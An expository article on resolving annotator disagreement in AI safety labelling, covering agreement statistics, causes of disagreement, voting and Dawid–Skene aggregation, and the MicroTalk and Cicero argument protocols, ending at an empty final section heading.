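# Resolving disagreement between annotators by argument: methods, evidence and limits for AI safety labelling

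## What annotators disagree about, and when a label is a normative judgement

Data annotation means labelling examples so that developers can train or test a machine learning system on them. An annotator, who may be a person or a language model, looks at an item (a sentence, a comment, a chatbot's reply) and chooses a label from a fixed list. In safety labelling the list is often just "safe" and "unsafe", and the annotator judges whether an AI system's input, output or conduct breaches a safety norm. Annotators frequently disagree. Most projects then count votes, but a smaller line of research has annotators give reasons, answer each other and revise their labels. Whether that is worth the effort depends a good deal on what they disagree about.

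Developers use safety labels at nearly every stage of model development, as Oesterling, Ren and colleagues explain in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026). The labels serve as training data, supply the reward signal that steers a model during training, and let developers evaluate the finished model. Guardrail models, which check another model's output, also depend on them. If annotators habitually mark warnings about poisons as unsafe, a model trained on their labels will tend to withhold such warnings.

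According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), projects traditionally collect several labels for each item because spam and inconsistency are common, and a single label doesn't show whether the annotator was careful. They compare the labels and treat agreement as a guarantee of quality. Three annotators per item is typical. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), for instance, three native speakers independently labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. Projects then have to combine the labels into one, which is called aggregation and is most simply done by majority vote.

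Suppose, as a running example, that a developer's rule counts a reply as unsafe if it materially helps someone cause harm. A worried parent asks an AI system which household cleaners must not be mixed, and the reply lists the combinations that give off poisonous gas. Two annotators label the reply "safe" and a third labels it "unsafe". Majority voting makes the final label "safe" and discards the dissent. Whether discarding it is right depends on why the third annotator dissented, which the vote does not record.

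### How much annotators agree

Projects usually measure how much annotators disagree before examining why. The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label. (*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) lists "percent", "observed" and "exact" agreement among its other names.) Raw agreement overstates how reliable annotators are when one label is much more common than the other, because two people who both choose "safe" nearly all the time will match on most items even if they don't read them.

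Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected if each annotator handed out labels at random while keeping to their own overall rates. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

so that kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 replies, and each marks 90 of them safe and 10 unsafe. They both choose "safe" on 85 replies, both choose "unsafe" on 5, and split on the remaining 10. Observed agreement is 0.90, which sounds excellent. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 for "safe" plus 0.1 × 0.1 for "unsafe", or 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, about 0.44. The lower figure fits what happened on the replies that matter most: at least one annotator marked 15 replies unsafe, and they agreed on only 5 of those. Had each annotator marked half the replies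 unsafe, the same 90% raw agreement would have given a chance level of 0.50 and a kappa of 0.80.

*Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends Cohen's kappa for two annotators and the similar Fleiss' kappa for more than two. According to *Consistency is Key* (2023), such measures of agreement have long been the standard indicator of a dataset's quality. They cannot show that a label is correct, because annotators who make the same mistake still agree. They also do not distinguish between causes of disagreement.

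### Why the third annotator said "unsafe"

The dissenter may have made a mistake. Many safety datasets show annotators both the user's message and the system's reply but ask for only one label, and Oesterling and colleagues note that people told to judge the reply may judge the whole exchange instead. In the cleaner case, someone might have chosen a label in reaction to the words "poisonous gas". Such inconsistency is not rare. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. A cheap check is to give the same person the same item again later. *Consistency is Key* recommends measuring annotators' agreement with themselves in this way and notes that researchers rarely report it.

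Missing context produces the same two-to-one split among people who are paying full attention. If the labelling tool shows the reply without the parent's question, annotators have to imagine who asked, and two imagine a parent while the third imagines a poisoner. Fleisig and colleagues report that labelling tasks often supply minimal context, and they cite a survey of Mechanical Turk crowdworkers in which more than half wanted more context when a task was confusing. Annotators can at least flag the problem. For *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat* (2023), three annotators named the rule each comment had broken and recorded whether understanding why required outside knowledge.

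The rule can also be unclear. Even an annotator who can see the whole conversation could go back and forth on what "materially" means when the same warning is printed on the bottle. This is ambiguity in the strict sense, where the item or the rule leaves something open even for one person. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) contrasts precise rules with open-textured standards, and suggests that annotators may turn a standard into a simpler private rule, for example that every image of a bleeding person depicts violence. Three annotators could therefore each be consistent while applying different rules.

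The usual remedy for imprecise guidelines is a pilot round. The *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* have at least two experts label 40 or 50 articles blind, then discuss their disagreements to find imprecise definitions. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a similar process, in which the guidelines were revised after a pilot of about 50 samples and five annotators then labelled each item independently. All five chose different labels on about 1% of items, which the paper cites as evidence that the remaining disagreement did not come from unclear guidelines. This evidence is weak, because a rule with two plausible readings would split five annotators three to two, and the 1% figure doesn't count such splits.

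Finally, the dissenter may understand the rule exactly as the others do, know that a parent is asking, and still hold that an AI system should not give anyone a list of poisonous mixtures, because one misuse would outweigh many useful warnings. This disagreement is about values, and such cases are the strongest for perspectivism, the view that differing labels on some tasks are information to keep. But a stable disagreement alone does not prove that annotators differ in their values. In *ARGUS* (2026), seven students judged whether online comments contained a story, which is hardly a moral question. They still fell into two groups, and the stricter annotators stayed stricter across the whole dataset.

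*Why Don’t You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) estimates how common each cause is in 2,574 tweets on which five crowdworkers had disagreed about offensiveness. A trained linguist assigned likely reasons to each tweet. The first reason listed was subjectivity for 1,699 tweets (66%), ambiguous wording for 503 (20%), missing information for 360 (14%) and sloppy work for 12. About 40% of the tweets received more than one reason. The dataset's strict quality control keeps sloppiness low, and its topics (the pandemic, a US election and Black Lives Matter) push subjectivity up. The linguist also inferred the reasons from the tweets without asking the people who had disagreed, and the scheme had no category for an unclear rule. When a second linguist labelled 200 of the tweets, Cohen's kappa was 0.591, which indicates only moderate agreement about the reasons.

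Different causes of disagreement call for different responses. Oesterling and colleagues prescribe training and quality control for slips, redrafting for an ambiguous policy, and deliberation about whose perspectives to accommodate where values differ. They add that the line between an ambiguous policy and a difference of values is often blurry. In the cleaner case, for example, whoever defines "materially" has to decide how many parents would need to be warned to justify a given risk of misuse, and the dissenter may disagree about that.

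### Asking for facts and asking for verdicts

The form of the question also changes the answers. In a factual annotation setting, annotators judge only whether a stated feature is present in the item, such as whether a reply names two products that give off poisonous gas when mixed. In a normative annotation setting, they judge whether the item meets or breaches a norm, such as whether the reply breaks the rule on material help. Normative judgements invite justification. An annotator who finds a breach can point to a feature of the reply and the words of the rule that forbid it, and another can answer that the rule does not cover that feature.

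Annotators disagree about factual labels too. Fleisig and colleagues mention an image task in which people disagreed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". Factual and normative labels differ in what the annotator has to decide. That difference may matter in practice, because collecting the facts and applying the rule mechanically may not be enough to reach a verdict.

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and a set of guidelines for online comments, each of which forbade three features. A dog broke the pet code, for example, if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code, the researchers gathered 2,000 images or comments and had Mechanical Turk workers label them under two conditions, with 20 labels per item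 in each. In the factual condition, annotators said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a violation if any answer was yes. In the normative condition, annotators read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict. Nobody worked in both conditions for the same code.

The two procedures gave different results, even though the codes forbade only the listed features. Labels from the factual condition implied more violations under all four codes, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. When tested item by item, the difference was significant for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals whose factual labels were contentious. Annotators also reported 11 of the 12 features less often in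 the normative condition, where they were judging whether the code had been violated.

To test whether people who had read the code labelled differently because they knew more about the situation, the researchers added a third condition, in which annotators answered the factual questions after learning the purpose, such as judging whether the clothes suited an office or school. Their labels still differed significantly from the normative ones. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the reasons before the verdict.

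Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, only as an interpretation, that annotators gave close calls the benefit of the doubt, perhaps because a factual error merely misdescribes the world, whereas a wrongful finding of violation may hurt someone. If this is right, the leniency need not carry over to safety labelling. A false "violation" does some harm to the dog's owner, but a false "safe" label on an AI system's reply may do more harm to a stranger, and annotators who have that stranger in mind could lean towards severity.

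The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on held-out items with normative labels. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. The average loss was equivalent to corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the training and validation data. For comments, switching a small model to normative labels improved its performance by 5.54%, while moving to a larger model without changing the labels improved it by 2.12%. The gap on comments was not statistically significant in every test. In all of these comparisons, the researchers treated the normative labels as correct. That suits a system meant to reproduce human verdicts, but they leave open whether people judge better by settling the facts first.

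In the household cleaners example, all three annotators would say yes if asked whether the reply names dangerous mixtures. If a developer converts that yes into "unsafe", a two-to-one vote for "safe" becomes a unanimous vote for "unsafe", even though no annotator has changed their mind.

### Whose standard the annotator applies

A project also chooses whose standard its annotators use. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two approaches to labelling data for natural language processing (NLP). In descriptive annotation, the project encourages annotators to give their own views, so the dataset becomes a survey of beliefs. This suits a sociologist studying attitudes to hate speech. In prescriptive annotation, which suits a platform enforcing its content policy, the project asks annotators to set their own views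 aside and apply one belief written into its guidelines.

Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Their raw agreement was 73.9%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. The prescriptive group said whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines, and reached 93.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.78. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, but with only a one-sentence definition. Their agreement was 72.5%, with a kappa of 0.15, no better than the descriptive group's.

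The detailed guidelines raised agreement, while the instruction to be objective had no measurable effect by itself. The researchers had deliberately picked posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one, so the effect of the guidelines is more impressive, but the low agreement figures are not representative of ordinary posts. High agreement in the prescriptive group shows that the annotators applied the guidelines consistently, but it doesn't show whether the guidelines drew the line in the right place.

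Prescriptive annotation fixes the source of the standard, while a normative setting fixes the type of question. "Descriptive" has two meanings: Röttger and colleagues use it for an annotator's own view, and Balagopalan and colleagues use it for labels that report features. Balagopalan's team classes both of Röttger's approaches as descriptive in its own sense, because both collect assessments of (subjective) facts and neither asks directly whether there is a violation. That seems a little strict for a question about meeting "the criteria for hate speech", which is already close to a verdict. Still, the distinctions do cut across each other, as questions about the household cleaners show.

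| | Annotator's own view (descriptive) | One given standard (prescriptive) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual setting | Would you call this list of mixtures detailed? | Does the reply name at least two products, as the guidelines define "product"? |
| Normative setting | Do you think an AI system ought to give this reply? | Does the reply break the rule on material help? |

"Normative annotation" appears to have no settled meaning in the literature. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) uses "normative" to describe disagreement between psychiatrists who rate AI replies from different clinical frameworks. *VideoNorms* (2025) uses it for behaviour that follows the norm. In *NormBank* (2023), annotators use "norm labels" to describe what people expect in a given situation, without judging it themselves. In *Classifying Argumentative Relations Using Logical Mechanisms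 and Argumentation Schemes* (2021), annotators marked whether a claim advocates or opposes something. This was a factual task about normative claims, and agreement was high, at 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. Here, normative annotation means a task in which annotators give a verdict under a norm, which is closest to the sense used by Balagopalan and colleagues.

Safety labelling under a developer's policy belongs in the bottom right cell of the table, where the question is normative and the standard is given. The example of the three annotators labelling the parent's reply belongs there too, but their standard is a single sentence, about as much guidance as Röttger's control group had.

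## The case for independent votes

Majority voting is cheap because the project doesn't have to schedule discussions or pay annotators to write reasons. Anyone who holds the stored labels can recompute the result, so the procedure is easy to audit. Annotators work apart, so a confident colleague can't persuade the others to change their labels. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) consider majority voting adequate for objective tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, though it removes minority views on subjective ones.

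A mathematical argument also supports voting. If annotators make mistakes independently, a majority of them will rarely be wrong about the same item, so the majority vote can be more reliable than any single annotator.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first theorem of this kind in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jury Theorems* gives a modern statement. A group chooses between two alternatives by majority vote, and one alternative is correct. The theorem has two conditions:

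- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on the probability that another is right.
- Competence: every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting odd sizes only, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

With five annotators, the majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right, which has probability

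10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

For p = 0.6, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority of five annotators is right 68.3% of the time. This rises to 84.6% with 25 annotators and about 98% with 101. Enough mediocre annotators can therefore produce very good labels.

If p is 0.4, however, the majority vote of five annotators is correct only 31.7% of the time, and that of 25 annotators only 15.4%, so hiring more people makes the labels worse. Unequal skill can also make a majority vote less accurate than the best annotator. If one annotator is right 90% of the time and the other four 60%, their majority is right 78.6% of the time, so the project would do better to use the first annotator's labels alone.

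### When annotators share their mistakes

Keeping annotators apart does not make their errors independent. *Jury Theorems* lists several common causes that can push isolated voters in the same direction, including shared evidence, shared concepts and a noisy room. In safety labelling, all the annotators read the same guidelines, and if their tool hides the parent's question, none of them sees it.

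Suppose five annotators are each right 60% of the time overall, as before, but some replies are harder to label than others. Each annotator has a 0.8 probability of correctly labelling the two thirds of replies that are straightforward. For the remaining third, which are misleading, perhaps because a harmless reply contains alarming words, that probability is 0.2. The majority gets 94.2% of the straightforward replies right and 5.8% of the misleading ones, or 64.7% overall, compared with 68.3% under full independence. Extra annotators barely help, and accuracy cannot pass 66.7% however many the project hires, because the majority of a larger group is more likely to get the misleading replies wrong.

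Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) write that real voters "notoriously" violate independence, and they prove a more modest theorem, which requires only that voters be competent more often than they are misled. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones under this condition, but even a very large group remains fallible.

Statisticians often express the loss as an effective number of votes. If n annotators' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry roughly as much information as

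n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. A correlation of only 0.2 reduces ten votes to about 3.6.

Language models used as annotators seem to share many of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten open-weight models that judged which of two replies was better, and estimated that their votes provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges would, even when all ten agreed. Neither model family nor prompt style nor training seed accounted for the shared errors. Ignoring these errors can change a conclusion. In one sample of 100 pairs of replies, the same 1,000 votes gave a test statistic of 2.03 when every vote counted as a separate observation and 1.52 when each pair counted once. Only the first figure passes the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single model outperformed the whole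 panel, and that established aggregation methods could not close the gap between the panel's performance and Condorcet's prediction. People with varied backgrounds may well share fewer errors than models do, but a project would have to measure that before relying on it.

### Estimating who is reliable

Majority voting gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the correct answers. They wrote about patient records, where several doctors may take different histories from the same patient.

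Their model contains an unknown true label for each item, the overall frequency of each true label, and an error table for each annotator. The table gives the probability that the annotator chooses each label, given the true label. For safety labels, the table records how often the annotator flags unsafe items and how often they flag safe ones.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a numerical example that carries over directly to safety labels. Suppose 20% of items are unsafe, and three annotators with these error rates label one reply:

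| Annotator | Flags an unsafe item | Flags a safe item | Label for this reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | unsafe |
| B | 65% | 30% | unsafe |
| C | 90% | 20% | safe |

The probability that the reply is unsafe and receives these three labels is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The probability that it is safe and receives them is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Dividing each by their sum gives an 11% chance that the reply is unsafe and an 89% chance that it is safe. This result differs from the majority vote of "unsafe" because A and B often flag safe items and C rarely misses an unsafe one.

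In practice nobody knows the error tables in advance. The solution is to alternate between estimating the labels and estimating the tables, a procedure known as expectation maximisation (EM). *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips labelled for emotions such as boredom, used it in four steps:

1. Estimate the most likely true label of every item from the annotators' labels.
2. Treat those estimates as correct and compute each annotator's error rates.
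3. Use the error rates to recompute the most likely labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a fixed number of rounds is over.

The method can extract information from annotators whom a vote would handle badly. If an annotator flags nearly everything, their "safe" labels are much more informative than their "unsafe" ones. An annotator whose labels are unrelated to the items has no effect on the result.

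*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the two approaches on simulated annotators, and the Dawid–Skene model recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. The gap widened to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, which would be the more dangerous error in safety work. But the simulation generated each vote independently. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the model's key assumption is that, once the true label is fixed, one annotator's choice gives no further information about another's. When this assumption fails, multiplying the probabilities together, as in the example above, is a mistake.

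The model relies only on the annotators' agreement with one another, which is why *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) likens it to "a popularity contest for labels". Suppose the developer's rule clearly permits ordinary safety warnings, but seven of ten annotators flag any reply that mentions poisonous gas. Step 1 marks the warnings as unsafe. Step 2 then records the three annotators who read the rule correctly as people who miss unsafe items. Step 3 gives their "safe" labels less weight, so each further round reinforces the original mistake.

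The result may also look very certain. If the model rates all ten annotators as 80% accurate, and safe and unsafe replies are equally common, a seven-to-three split gives odds of 256 to 1 in favour of "unsafe", because the calculation treats the misreading shared by seven annotators as seven separate pieces of evidence.

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) argue that such cases are common. They cite ZenCrowd, a system for linking names in text to the right entities, which could not exceed 85% precision however many annotators it used. A project can guard against the problem by mixing in items whose labels it already treats as correct (gold labels), or by using a model that also estimates how difficult each item is. Neither method lets the three careful annotators explain the rule to the other seven. Drapeau's team had annotators argue instead, and reported higher accuracy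 than voting or EM on a difficult task.

### What happens when annotators influence each other

Good evidence shows that communication can do harm. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students, in 12 groups of 12, sat in isolated cubicles. They answered each question five times and were paid for accuracy. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing.

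When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged, but their collective error did not fall significantly. The truth ended up nearer the edge of their range of estimates, and sometimes outside it, yet the students became more confident.

The researchers used an identity that helps interpret this result. With squared errors, the average individual error equals the collective error plus the diversity of the estimates (their variance). If diversity falls while collective error stays the same, the average individual error must also fall, so the typical student improved by moving towards the average. But anyone who later consulted the group and took its close agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled. A labelling project would make the same mistake if it showed annotators the running tally and then counted five matching labels as five independent opinions.

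The students exchanged only numbers, however, and could not give reasons. Their collective error even fell slightly, partly by luck. Most guesses were too low, but a few enormous ones inflated the average that the students saw, which pulled their guesses upwards. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) models such convergence mathematically and concludes that whether social influence helps or harms a crowd depends on how diverse and how accurate the crowd was to begin with.

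*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), however, found that discussion made the crowd's average more accurate. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people first answered eight numerical questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, on their own. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them, after which everyone could revise their own estimates. In the 280 groups with complete data, the average of the answers from four groups had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial answers.

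Revising answers to the undiscussed questions reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, so a second chance to think does not explain the gain. None of seven simple rules for combining the initial numbers matched the groups' accuracy. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants rated "we shared arguments and reasoned together" as the main way they had reached agreement. These ratings are self-reported, but they fit the other results.

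Independence still mattered in this experiment, but only between groups. Discussion made answers more alike within each group and less alike across groups. Averaging revised answers from people in different groups gave 26% less error than averaging the same number of answers from people in the same group.

The headline figure may not apply to a labelling project. One group answer was no more accurate than the average of five initial answers, and two group answers were no more accurate than the average of ten. A project with three or five annotators per item can form at most one group, so the experiment does not show that replacing its vote with a discussion would improve accuracy. Copying the design would require several separate panels for each item, at several times the cost. The questions in the experiment were also about quantities that anyone can look up.

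### What a vote presupposes about a norm

Condorcet's theorem and the Dawid–Skene model both require a correct label that exists before anyone votes. This assumption is usually harmless for factual labels, such as whether a reply names two cleaning products. Whether moral judgements can be correct in this way is controversial, as *Jury Theorems* acknowledges. A project that applies a written rule can avoid much of that controversy, because the correct label can be set by a convention that people already share or an interpretation that the developer has already settled, provided that neither depends on the outcome of the vote.

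But an ambiguous question may have no correct answer. If the developer has never decided how much help counts as "material", there may be no fact about whether the reply to the worried parent breaks the rule. The annotators then have no probability of being right, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer two votes to one.

The Dawid–Skene model would still return an answer. An annotator who holds that no AI system should list poisonous mixtures will flag many replies that the others pass. The model will estimate that she has a high false alarm rate and discount her "unsafe" labels, although she may have read every reply carefully. Her error table then measures how far her standard differs from her colleagues'.

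A developer can instead treat the majority as having the authority to set the label, so that the reply is safe because two of the three annotators called it safe. Navajas and colleagues mention that people may prefer simple majorities because majority voting shares responsibility and avoids elitism. But the argument from cancelling errors no longer applies, since there is no independent answer for the annotators to get wrong. The label's legitimacy depends on who votes and why their verdict should bind anyone else. Unlike elected legislators, three crowdworkers have no mandate from the parents who need the warning or from the people whom a poisoner might harm, and two of them can outvote the only one who noticed a rare danger.

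## The case for argument, and how the exchanges are run

In an argument exchange, annotators who disagree see or answer each other's reasons and may then change their labels. This gives someone who has found the right label a chance to show the others why it is right, which they can't do when annotators only vote. For example, the three annotators who knew that the developer's rule permits ordinary safety warnings might have persuaded the other seven by pointing to a sentence in it.

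The case for such exchanges assumes that people can often recognise a right answer that they would not have found alone. A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose there are two possible labels. Let c be the share of all labels that annotators change after an exchange, and q the share of those changes that replace a wrong label with the right one. Accuracy then changes by

cq − c(1 − q) = c(2q − 1).

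If annotators change 20% of the labels and three quarters of the changes are corrections, accuracy rises by 10 percentage points. If half are corrections, accuracy stays the same however many labels change. If fewer than half are, accuracy falls further as more persuasive arguments lead annotators to change more labels. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets out a protocol in which two consultants argue over several turns. It calls a switch to the right answer "recovery" and a switch away from it "overthinking".

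### MicroTalk

Drapeau and colleagues designed MicroTalk for crowdworkers who are not online at the same time. They tested it on a task in which annotators decide whether a sentence shows that a named person lived in a named place. The official guidelines contain conventions a newcomer would not guess. Anyone who has held national office counts as having lived in that country, so a sentence mentioning Botswana's president, Ian Khama, is enough for the label "true". Working in a place does not count as living there. Annotators must also ignore anything they know from outside the sentence.

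MicroTalk consists of three short tasks:

- Assess: the annotator chooses a label.
- Justify: the annotator explains the label in a free text box.
- Reconsider: the annotator reads a reason for the opposite label, then keeps or changes their own.

The software stores at most one reason for each label. Annotators write a reason if their label does not have one yet, and they read the opposing reason if it exists. Suppose five annotators judge the reply about household cleaners one after another, and nobody changes their mind:

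| Annotator | First label | Writes a reason | Reads an opposing reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | yes | no, none exists yet |
| 2 | safe | no | no, none exists yet |
| 3 | unsafe | yes | yes, from annotator 1 |
| 4 | unsafe | no | yes, from annotator 1 |
| 5 | safe | no | yes, from annotator 3 |

This takes ten tasks: five Assess, two Justify and three Reconsider. If all five annotators had chosen "safe", it would have taken six, and the first annotator's reason would have been wasted. MicroTalk still always collects a reason from the first annotator, which adds at most one task per item. The researchers considered waiting until somebody disagreed, but by then annotators 1 and 2 would have left without giving reasons, and only annotator 5 would have had anything to read. If later annotators kept disagreeing in the same way, the project would then need 12 tasks to complete three Reconsider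 tasks.

If annotator 3 reads the opposing reason and switches to "safe", MicroTalk deletes her reason for "unsafe", because she did not trust it enough to keep her label. This removes some weak arguments, but it can also remove a good one if the annotator is timid. Annotators 1 and 2 never see the case for "unsafe", so it cannot change their labels, however strong it is. When the budget for an item runs out, the software still has to aggregate the final labels, which it does by majority vote or by expectation maximisation (EM), the method behind the Dawid–Skene model.

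Earlier prototypes worked less well. In one, annotators read a reason for each side before choosing a label, but they were no more likely to choose correctly. In the final version, they commit to a label first. Another prototype required them to refer to numbered rules in the guidelines, which was cumbersome.

Most worryingly, bad arguments moved almost as many annotators away from the right label as good arguments moved towards it, so q, as defined above, was little better than one half. The researchers therefore looked for annotators who were harder to fool, whom they called "discerning". Selecting them with questions from the American law school admission test gave inconsistent results. Selecting people who wrote long justifications worked, but the researchers doubted that it would work for other tasks. They settled on the Flesch–Kincaid readability score, which rises with the length of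 the sentences and words in a text. During training, each annotator justified their answers to five gold questions. Those whose justifications scored above the median on at least four questions counted as discerning.

The score separated some good reasoning from bad, although it does not measure logic. One sentence in the task mentioned Bush and his secretary of state. An accurate annotator inferred from this that Bush must hold national office, which made the rule about national officials relevant. A less accurate annotator wrote only "He was president", which is true but relies on knowledge from outside the sentence.

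### What MicroTalk's figures show

In a controlled comparison, 51 annotators only labelled ten sentences, while 116 others labelled them, justified their labels and then reconsidered. The first group's labels were 59% accurate, and the second group's final labels were 71% accurate. The second group had already reached 66% before reconsidering, which accounts for more than half of the difference. Writing a reason may lead people to check the rules more carefully. The second group could also have learned from opposing reasons on earlier sentences, and Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that the two groups had different kinds of annotators. Still, a project might get much of this benefit by requiring written reasons, without showing them to anyone.

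Reconsidering added the other five points, but with help that a real project would lack. The researchers took the opposing reasons from the most accurate annotators in an earlier run, whom they could identify only because they already knew the right answers.

Discerning annotators improved much more, from 63% on their first labels to 78% after reconsidering. Their first labels were no better than other people's, so the filter seems to have selected people who were good at judging arguments. However, the researchers applied the filter after collecting the data and compared several cutoffs, so the size of the effect is less certain.

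The researchers also tested whether the money would be better spent on more votes. They collected responses from 37 annotators who used MicroTalk and 68 who only assessed, then simulated hiring them in 1,000 random orders, at five cents per task, until a fixed budget for each item ran out. MicroTalk with discerning annotators and EM reached 84% accuracy. Without argument, EM reached 64% and majority voting 58%, and accuracy stopped improving after three or four votes because additional annotators mostly repeated the same mistakes.

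Much of this advantage came from the filter. Without it, MicroTalk did only as well as simple voting at a budget of 30 cents per item. Simple voting had no filter in this comparison, but adding one probably wouldn't have helped much, since the filter barely affected first labels. The budget also doesn't seem to include the cost of training people who then fail to qualify. MicroTalk was also slower, taking a median of 25 minutes for 20 sentences, compared with 15 for voting.

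The choice of sentences is a more serious problem. The researchers ranked sentences by how badly earlier annotators had labelled them. Of the 25 hardest, 20 were cases in which the person had lived in the place, and the experiments used only those 20. The right answer was therefore always "true", so anything that pushed annotators towards "true" counted as an improvement in accuracy, and an annotator who chose "true" without reading anything would have scored 100%. Testing argument on difficult items is still reasonable, since voting is enough for the easy ones.

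The guidelines may well have created such a push. Someone arguing for "true" could cite the rule about national officials, while someone arguing for "false" often had only a doubt. Because the set contained no false items, the results can't show how often the same arguments would have persuaded annotators that someone lived in a place when the sentence didn't support it. A comparable test of safety labelling would use only harmless replies that look alarming. Any procedure that made annotators more lenient would do very well on it, even if it also led them to approve dangerous replies. The sample was also small, so a gap of 20 percentage points on 20 sentences is a difference of four sentences.

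In a further experiment, the researchers wrote their own counterarguments for five sentences and randomly showed annotators either one of these expert arguments or one by another annotator. Annotators changed their labels 46% of the time after reading an expert argument and 20% of the time after reading another annotator's, so c more than doubled. The proportion of changes that led to the right label, q, was about the same in both cases. Accuracy after reconsidering was 80% with expert arguments and 71% with annotators' arguments, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. If q had been below one half, the same increase in c would have made the labels worse.

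### Cicero

Three of MicroTalk's four designers then worked on a system that replaced the stored reason with a conversation. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Cicero* that a stored reason cannot address its reader's particular mistake. It is also impractical when an item has many possible labels, because the writer would have to argue against every alternative in advance.

In Cicero, two annotators who have chosen different labels meet in a chat window. They can see each other's labels, reply to each other's points and change their minds. Either can end the conversation, whether or not they agree. The researchers had first tried layouts modelled on social media threads and on lists of pros and cons, but annotators found them confusing.

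The software pairs only people who currently disagree about an item, and it never pairs the same two people twice on that item. The process ends when no such pair remains. Suppose one annotator labels the reply about cleaners "safe" and four label it "unsafe". If she persuades the first person she meets, he can then be paired with the three people he used to agree with, and two people can now argue for "safe". A persuasive minority argument, good or bad, can therefore reach everyone, including annotators who chose their labels early.

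In pilot tests, arguments were more convincing when they referred to the guidelines, but annotators did so inconsistently, which confused their partners. Chen and colleagues rewrote the guidelines for the "lived in" task as five rules with short names. An annotator could then argue that the "NonCountry" rule applied because Louisiana isn't a country. Citing a rule was easy and optional in Cicero, whereas MicroTalk's designers had found compulsory citations cumbersome. Annotators used the short names in 70% of all discussions and in 75% of those that ended on the right label. However, the researchers found no significant link between citing a rule and reaching the right answer; an annotator can cite a rule that doesn't apply.

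### Choosing and training people to argue

The first pilots gave annotators little training. An earlier version of *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) reports that many discussions failed because one or both partners did not understand the basic instructions. The researchers then tried MicroTalk's readability filter for discerning annotators. It greatly reduced the pool of annotators without improving the quality of their work, even though it had done very well on the same task before. Readability scores therefore look like a poor basis for choosing safety annotators.

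An interactive tutorial replaced the filter. It introduced each rule alongside a practice question and ended with a quiz. Annotators who failed could try again a limited number of times. To take part in the main experiment, annotators also had to answer every gold question correctly. More than a third of the recruits for the discussion group and more than half of those for the comparison group failed to qualify.

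The tutorial also taught people how to argue. After labelling a practice sentence, annotators chose the best justification from a list and learned what was wrong with the others, such as failing to cite a rule or drawing a conclusion that the sentence did not support. This seems sensible, given how readily MicroTalk's annotators had accepted bad arguments. But the researchers did not test Cicero without this training, so it is unclear how much the training contributed to the results.

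### What Cicero's figures show

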